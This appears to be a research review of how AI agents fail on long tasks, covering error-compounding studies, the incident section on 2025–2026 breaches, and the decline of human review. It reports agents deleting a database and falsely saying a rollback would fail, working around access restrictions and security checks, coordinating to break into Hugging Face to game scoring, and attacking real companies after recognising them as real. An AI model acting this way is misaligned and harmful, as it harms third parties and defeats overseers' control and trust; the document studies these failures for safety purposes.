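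Larger models did better on this task at medium lengths but not at the longest. At eight links, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 7% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 13%, far below the three large models. At 16 links, the large models had lost this advantage, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest success rate of all nine models, at 33%. Across the six open models, per-step accuracy had a correlation of only 0.36 with the logarithm of model size, which means little with so few models. Mittal doesn't give recovery rates by model, so the study provides only weak evidence that larger models err later and none that they recover more often.

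Mittal also tried to separate the effect of more steps from that of more text. Giving all the instructions at once lowered success overall but didn't change how fast it fell with the number of steps. Shortening the agent's history made success fall faster. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and the length of the context doesn't. The claim about context length is too strong, because a shortened history may leave out something the agent needs.

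*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps and by joining several tasks together. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Success tended to hold up for small extensions and then collapse, earliest on websites and later in operating systems and databases.

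The robot-arm tasks have the clearest published figures:

| | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 agent | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 agent | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

A constant hazard could explain the first drop only if the second level were about 12 times as long as the first for the GPT-5 agent and about 36 times as long for the Claude 4 agent. The drop more likely shows that planning several movements together is much harder than planning one. It isn't evidence that agents become more error-prone as they work, because in these tests the model wrote a complete plan before the simulator carried it out and couldn't see or respond to a dropped block.

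The website and operating-system results have a different problem. The researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run, and some of those successes must have been lucky. A task with a 60% chance of success would be included more often than not, and would then be counted as having a 100% success rate. The measured success rate would therefore drop at the first extension even if the added steps caused no failures.

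None of this shows whether stronger models recover from errors more often. The study gives no recovery rates, and neither of its two models was clearly better on the robot tasks. In the web, operating-system and database tasks, the gap between the models narrowed as both their scores approached zero.

### One error after another

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 involved work in a computer terminal, 565 software engineering and 102 biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the researchers also had a right-or-wrong label for every step of the terminal and software runs.

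Errors came in clusters, whereas the compounding formula assumes that they are independent. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Rahman and colleagues say that one error makes another 11 to 14 times more likely, but some of the clustering of errors probably comes from differences between runs. If agents had a 2% error rate in 90% of runs and a 40% error rate in the rest, a wrong step would follow a wrong step 28% of the time and a correct step 4% of the time, even if no error caused another. The same problem arises when interpreting METR's curves.

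Some errors clearly cause others. If an agent forgets to exclude deleted customers from a table, every later total based on that table will be wrong. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to classify mistakes and found that the share not caused by earlier mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, while the total number of mistakes rose. Most of the increase therefore came from mistakes caused by earlier ones, and the chance of a first error at each step may not have risen at all.

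Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but only 19% in terminal work. Both sets of runs came from the same five models, so the gap is unlikely to reflect capability. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to feedback, since an agent can learn from a failing software test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked. Noticing the mistake made little difference by itself. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed, and in terminal work they recovered in 18% if they noticed and 16% if they didn't.

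These recovery figures are provisional. Rahman and colleagues describe them as directional and don't break them down by model. Evidence that newer models recover better comes mainly from Duan and colleagues' comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kwa and colleagues saw a similar change when they read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

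### Why longer tasks are harder

The five explanations in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* imply different patterns in the chance of error at each step. Greater demands for judgment and specialised knowledge could make a long task harder from the start, with no change along the way. Random slips would keep the chance of error constant. Unfamiliar conditions, the agent's own past mistakes and poor budgeting would make it rise. Poor budgeting does the most harm when time or computing power is nearly gone.

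The author thinks random slips are definitely part of the explanation. Missing knowledge seems a less likely cause in METR's tests, because models know a lot about the subjects tested. The essay also cites the falling failure rate in METR's data as evidence against the simplest version of the random-slip explanation, which assumes a constant hazard. Zhao's result greatly weakens that objection. A stronger objection is that models have different time horizons in different fields, which a single failure rate per minute can't explain. The author suspects that simple versions of the self-conditioning explanation will fail too, but offers no evidence for this.

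The explanations also imply different remedies. Restarting an agent with a clean history might help if its own mistakes are confusing it, but it wouldn't supply missing knowledge. More frequent testing would help with slips that a test can detect.

### What a late error costs

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours, and a single fatal error causes each failure. The table shows when that error would happen on average, in hours of expert work, if the hazard followed a Weibull curve.

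| Hazard during the task | k | Failures in the first half | Sound work before the error | Work after the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling | 0.6 | 73% | 3.8 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 59% | 5.3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 32% | 7.4 hours | 4.6 hours |

A rising chance of error makes failures milder if an error spoils only the work after it and nobody notices until the end, because errors tend to come later, when less work depends on them. It makes failures worse if an error destroys earlier work, for example by overwriting the only copy. Saving copies where the agent can't change them would prevent most of that loss.

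How the hazard changes during a task also limits how late the fatal error can come on average as models improve. As failures on a given task become rare, the average position of the fatal error approaches k/(k + 1) of the way through. This limit is 50% for a constant hazard, 38% for the falling hazard in the table, and 67% for the rising one.

In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues included in their benchmark, the first mistake came at about step 18 of 28 in software engineering and step 12 of 35 in terminal work. The runs continued for an average of about 10 more steps in software engineering and 22 in terminal work. In about 84% of failed runs across the two fields, the last step looked correct, so a person who checked only the end of the run could easily accept the work.

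These figures measure lost work and leave out harm outside the task. Rahman and colleagues also searched the runs for unsafe actions, and their main judge model flagged 65, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and deleted files to keep going. The study gives no rate for each stage of a run, so it doesn't establish that the chance of a harmful action rises as a run goes on. But a late error can do far more damage than failing the task would. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

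## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

The worst known incidents of 2026 were much larger than those of 2025. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted one customer's database, which the customer then restored. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems that failures get worse as models improve, because the later agents also had harder tasks, fewer safeguards and much more time, and the number of similar runs that ended harmlessly is mostly unknown.

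The table compares five cases. All except the first happened while developers were testing their own models.

| Agent | Task | What it did beyond the task | Harm | Could anyone undo it? | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's coding agent (July 2025) | Build an app | Deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | Temporary loss of business records | Yes | The user, while working with the agent |
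| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Find a faster way to train a small model | Published its result against instructions | A private result became public | No | OpenAI, quickly |
| OpenAI's test agents (July 2026) | Exploit specified flaws in test programs | Broke into Hugging Face | Theft of private code, data and credentials | Only in part | Hugging Face, within days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Retrieve a secret from a simulated network | Attacked a real company | Theft of user data and deletion of records | Not the theft | Anthropic, in a later search |
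| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Retrieve a secret from a simulated network | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems and exposed a company's credentials | Only in part | A software registry removed the package, and Anthropic found the attack later |

### A deleted database and an unwanted post

The Replit agent needed little skill to do damage, because it already had access to the database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. By his account, it still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrote that a rollback would not work. He tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

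The second case depended much more on the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI asked it to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The public project it was working on had instructions to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, whereas earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

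Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a comparison of several models on one task, and the more persistent model took the more serious action. The harm was slight. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and a series of record-setting entries, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, cite it.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits for longer. This supports the idea that some failures on long tasks come from forgetting instructions, but forgetting can't explain all of them. In another run, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model openly wrote that it was working around the check.

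### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran it without the usual cyber safeguards to measure the limits of its models' abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they shared an internal service that supplied software, and they began using it to leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

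The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had found ways to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. They held these answers back on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would read a record of their work and reject the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

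According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. This reasoning contradicts the suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered this cheating at all.

Chance may have determined which agent first found a way in, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board then quickly joined the attack. This doesn't fit well with the idea that failures on hard tasks are mostly random. When agents share discoveries, their failures aren't independent, and one bad run can change the outcome of hundreds of others.

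According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Within 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but nobody can undo the copying of private data. The agents also tried to change Hugging Face's own code, but the change never reached a live product. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The harm was intrusion and theft, with little destruction.

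OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner:

- In May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it.

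Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

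Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers don't know why. The effects of a harmful run can also continue after it ends. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access.

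Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. A more serious limitation is that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They warn that its summaries may have described the agents too favorably or exaggerated how well they coordinated.

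### Three companies that did not know

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a secret on a simulated network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises.

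In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry of Python software, and the package stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

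Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published this account, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest attack was in April, about three months before the search.

These attacks took less technical skill than the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic says that its models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. But the attacks did require sustained work. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Mythos 5 tried to set up an account on the registry, it ran into one obstacle after another and kept trying alternatives. A model that lost track of its task after an hour would probably never have published the package.

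In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It also noted that only the newest model had stopped by itself, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The later assessment withdrew most of this. Anthropic restarted the newest model from various points in its run and found that it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's records to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to its models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task, and to their willingness to risk harm to finish it.

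The reversal is a good reason to be careful about treating any single incident as typical. One run can show that a model is capable of something, but finding out how often it happens requires repeated runs from the same starting point.

### The model and its circumstances

Each of these incidents required both a gap in the set-up and a model that would use it. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, but that its models should have behaved properly anyway. Because the gap and the model's behavior were both necessary, we can't say how much of the harm each caused. But we can ask how agents' behavior changes when only the set-up or only the model changes.

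In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task was more than 100 times lower than with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research models. If that result holds, an old model with light instructions could easily do more damage than a much more capable one with customer safeguards.

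Task difficulty mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to use the board. These two effects are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task has no natural point at which to stop.

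OpenAI's data also suggest that the choice of model mattered. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but these shares also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. Wijk and colleagues matched 1,074 records from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol to the message board. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, about 60% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

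The two models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This training seems the most likely reason for the gap, though the agents' reasoning budgets may also have differed. Greater capability could also have contributed, since OpenAI at first called the research model "even more capable", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

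OpenAI's most direct evidence on severity comes from one of the research model's training runs. As training progressed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

This result fits the prediction that more competent models do more damage, but it has another explanation. During training, some agents had earned rewards for copying hidden answers or tampering with their surroundings, which taught the model to do more of the same. The result shows that training can make a model's misconduct more serious, but not that greater capability would have done so without those rewards. OpenAI also measured how serious the communication was, not how much harm it caused.

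Anthropic's models don't show a steady trend either. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, while the newer Mythos 5 was much harder to stop. But in a simulated version of Mythos 5's incident, the even newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement.

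### The pauses that followed

OpenAI's first fix in July worked for about a day. After the shared service failed, the company closed the route that agents had used to gain administrator access, erased their messages and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route and started a new message board. The agents kept looking for openings until they found another, so one faulty setting alone does not explain the attack.

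The later measures were stricter. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search.

OpenAI had already paused internal use of its long-running model after the incidents described above. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that can interrupt a run. The monitor follows the whole run because a series of steps can do harm even if each step looks acceptable. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of staff use under the new safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were running in tests without OpenAI's customer safeguards.

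OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's results are a reason for some caution about such claims. Its new monitors that can stop agents during a run reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but those that review reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

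### Counting incidents

To tell whether stronger models fail more often or more severely, researchers need to know how many runs could have gone wrong. Anthropic is unusual in giving such a number. In July it found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. After finding a seventh, it searched 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. This second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because Anthropic included far more runs in which such an attack was unlikely or impossible. Anthropic did not break down either rate by model, so the rates can't show a trend across models.

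The seventh run shows how much the record of incidents depends on where people look. In that run, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search and found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Until then, Anthropic's earliest known incident had involved a newer model.

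It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one or 700, and Opus 4.7's four runs against the same company could count as one or four. Databases can also inflate the total by listing the same incident twice. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists Anthropic's three breaches under *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and again a month later under *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

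More use would produce worse incidents even if models stayed the same. Suppose every run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious breach. A developer that makes 10,000 runs a year has about a 10% chance of at least one breach, while one that makes a million should expect about ten. The worst of ten breaches will probably be worse than a single breach. Agents' permissions and workloads have also grown, which makes it even harder to compare the incidents of 2025 with those of 2026.

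Published incidents are also a poor sample for estimating average severity, because small failures rarely become news. Even careful records can understate how bad a failure might have been. When OpenAI tested its new safeguards on the long-running model, it classed all the misconduct that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The outcome was trivial, but the command could have destroyed hours of work if it had not timed out.

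A better record would include near misses like this one and state how many runs each model made, and with what permissions and safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators also establish whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the planned remedies would address it. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question.

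Anthropic plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with set criteria for what it reports and when. It may therefore report more incidents even if its models cause fewer.

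## Whether to compare models on the same tasks or on the tasks they are given

The agents behind the worst incidents of 2026 had harder tasks and more time than the Replit agent of 2025. When people give agents harder tasks and more time, failures can become more harmful even as the models improve. Suppose an old model fails 20% of one-hour tasks, and each failure wastes an hour of an engineer's time. A new model fails only 5% of the same tasks. Its users then start giving it eight-hour tasks, and it fails 20% of those, wasting eight hours each time.

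| | Old model, one-hour tasks | New model, one-hour tasks | New model, eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Severity of a failure | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Expected harm per task | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Expected harm per hour of work | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The new model cuts expected harm by three quarters on the old tasks. On the tasks people now give it, expected harm per hour is the same as before, but each failure does eight times as much harm. Someone choosing a model for a fixed job needs figures that compare models on the same tasks, while an insurer that pays for failures needs figures for the tasks each model is given.

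The new model is better at the long tasks too. If the old model had a constant hazard rate, it would fail about 83% of eight-hour tasks and cause an expected 6.7 units of harm per task. Harm per task rose to 1.6 units only because users switched to longer tasks, although they switched because the model had improved.

Two models can have the same expected harm per hour but different risks of a large loss. Over 80 hours of work, the old and new models each lose 16 units on average. The old model does 80 small tasks, so its total loss usually stays near the average and would almost never reach twice that. The new model does only ten tasks, and if its failures are independent, it would lose at least twice the average about 12% of the time.

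### Break-even points

The example assumes that severity grows in proportion to task length. More generally, suppose a failed task of L hours costs L^a units and the model fails with probability q. Then

expected harm per hour = q × L^(a − 1)

The table applies this to the eight-hour tasks. The last column gives the failure rate at which the new model would do as much harm per hour as the old one.

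| a | Severity of a failure | Expected harm per hour at 20% failure | Break-even failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.07 | 57% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 22.6 | 0.57 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 64 | 1.60 | 2.5% |

Severity grows more slowly than length (a below 1) if engineers can keep the finished parts of a failed task. It grows faster if mistakes spread to other systems, or if people give agents wider permissions for longer tasks. None of the studies covered here estimates a, so it's unclear which row is closest to real work.

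If the new model has a constant 5% chance of failing in each hour and severity is proportional to task length, its tasks of up to about two hours each carry less expected harm than the old model's one-hour tasks. Between two and 4.4 hours, expected harm is higher per task but lower per hour of work. Beyond 4.4 hours, it is higher on both measures. The new model would fail 34% of eight-hour tasks at this rate, so the 20% in the example assumes that the hourly chance of failure falls as a task goes on or that the long tasks are fairly easy for their length.

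Users may still prefer long tasks because handing over work takes time. Suppose each success saves as many hours as the task would take a person. After subtracting the time lost to failures, eight one-hour tasks save 7.2 hours and one eight-hour task saves 4.8. The long task saves more overall only if each handover, including instructions and checking, takes a person more than about 21 minutes. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, more complex tasks had both larger time savings and more failures, according to The Decoder.

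### What people hand over

Most uses of coding agents are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

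The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It thinks users were also learning to trust the agent and trying more ambitious work, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, people could hand over much longer tasks, and failures could become more severe, even if models became no more capable.

Running time is a rough measure of how much work people delegate. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on data from a software analytics company's customers, reports that the longest 0.1% of runs last about 94 minutes. One agent ran for over three hours mainly because it was waiting for automated tests.

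The value of the work has also risen. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model estimated what the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. If the severity of a failure is proportional to the value of the work, the failure rate would have had to fall by about 21% to keep expected harm per session constant. Success rates rose in sessions that produced code, but the price estimates are too coarse to show whether expected harm rose or fell. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and mistakes in that work are probably more likely to affect live systems.

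OpenAI's internal figures provide real failure rates for a rough version of the worked example. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, success rates rose at both task lengths between March and October 2026. A researcher who gave agents three-hour tasks in March and six-hour tasks in October would have seen the failure rate fall from 77% to 65%. If severity is proportional to length, expected harm fell by 16% per hour of work but rose by 69% per task. Many of these failures probably did little harm, though, because OpenAI counts a task as a failure if the agent needed human help to complete it. OpenAI's researchers were also using agents more, and their median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October.

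Outside software, there is less sign that people are handing over bigger tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use, in which the model works with a person, had become slightly more common in its chat and developer traffic by February 2026, and The Decoder describes usage in that period as getting simpler. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* reports that most tasks delegated to the Comet browser's agent in a 2025 study were mundane, such as editing documents and searching for products.

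### Whether people check less as agents improve

People seem to approve actions one by one less often as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening. This approach may work well when an agent goes off course slowly, but it helps little when a single command deletes a database.

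Manual approval may not be much of a safeguard either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, so manual approval may protect users least near the end of a long task. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative.

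The most detailed workplace evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company whose technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

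Human reviewers couldn't keep up as the number of pull requests roughly tripled and the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which, combined with the growth in pull requests, suggests that the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

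Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that reverts don't capture undetected defects or problems that emerge later. Weaker review could also keep reverts low if fewer people notice problems. The revert rate reflects how often changes fail, but not how much harm they do. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the harm from a bad change is proportional to its size, a flat revert rate would mean about 1.7 times as much expected harm per pull request and the same amount per line.

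The study can't show that developers checked less because models improved. The reviewers' doubled workload could by itself explain the thinner reviews, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of growing use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the same difficulty with a larger set of pull requests, because human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, including on changes with no traceable AI use. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

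*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to expect that rarer failures are harder to catch. In its experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks. They fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, and when they missed one they were usually confident that their solution was correct. They caught half of the hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between, though this last figure comes from just six people. If this holds more widely, users of an agent that rarely fails would be badly prepared for its next failure.

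Research on older kinds of automation supports this concern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices become complacent when a system is usually right, and that training does little to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. None of these studies compared how carefully people check a weaker and a stronger model on the same work, which would be the best test of whether people check more capable models less.

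### Risk compensation

People often take more risks when they feel safer, which is called risk compensation. For example, drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. The effect is usually small compared with the benefit of the safety measure, but it sometimes cancels that benefit or leaves people worse off.

By that standard, the users in the worked example respond very strongly. Their longer tasks cancel the whole reduction in expected harm per hour and make expected harm per task eight times as high as with the old model. If the hazard were constant, they could extend tasks only to about two hours while keeping expected harm per task at its old level.

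However, delegation has fewer natural limits than driving, since a motorist can only drive so close to the next car but a user can go from one-hour tasks to week-long ones. A motorist is also likely to be hurt in a crash, whereas an agent's failure may harm another company instead of the user. And users hand over longer tasks partly to save time, so they would have a reason to do so even if they felt no safer. Evidence from cars therefore makes risk compensation plausible for agents but gives little indication of its size.

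Some street designers use the same effect in reverse, making a road feel less certain so that drivers slow down. Software for agents could similarly show users, before they approve a command, how much it could destroy. The higher detection rate after visible failures suggests that such reminders might help, but that their effect could fade quickly.

### How limits on delegation change severity

Users could keep the new model on one-hour tasks and get the full benefit of its lower failure rate. If they want it to do eight-hour tasks, they can still limit how much they lose from each failure.

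Checkpoints, or saved copies of the work, reduce how much a failure destroys. Anthropic advises users to have a long-running agent save its work to a shared history after each meaningful unit, so they can go back if something goes wrong. How much this helps depends on when someone notices the error. The table assumes a constant hazard, frequent copies that the agent can't damage, and no harm outside the task.

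| Eight-hour task with a 20% failure rate | Severity of a failure | Expected harm per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No copies | 8 | 1.6 |
| Copies, error found at the end | about 4.2 | about 0.8 |
| Copies, error found within an hour | at most 1 | at most 0.2 |

Saving copies of the work along the way roughly halves the loss even if nobody checks it until the end, because only the work after the error has to be redone. Checking every hour brings expected harm per task back to the old model's level or below. But restoring a saved copy can't undo a sent email or recover stolen data.

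Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent that kind of harm. Suppose one in 50 of the new model's failures destroys a database, causing 1,000 units of harm, while the others cause eight units each. The average severity is then about 28 units, and expected harm is 5.6 units per task. Taking away the agent's permission to delete the database would bring average severity back to about eight units and expected harm back to about 1.6, even though failures would be just as frequent. A limit like this works only if the agent can't get around it, which is a growing problem with models that are good at overcoming obstacles. A strict limit may also block legitimate work and so make failures more frequent.

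Users often weaken such limits themselves. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let the agent run any or nearly any command.

Reviewing an action before it happens can prevent irreversible harm, which a later review can only keep from growing. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its developer platform seemed irreversible, so a person could reasonably approve each irreversible one in advance. But if that rate applied independently to every action, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action, so a check at the end of the run would often come too late.

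People can also focus their review on fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Automated review can handle the rest. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let through 116, while the testers let through 910, so an agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands for the check to let through as many as the testers did.

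Anthropic also compared the severity of harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severity was scored from 0 to 10, where 7 is as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This is rare evidence about severity in actual use, but the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks, and the flagged sessions are not typical.

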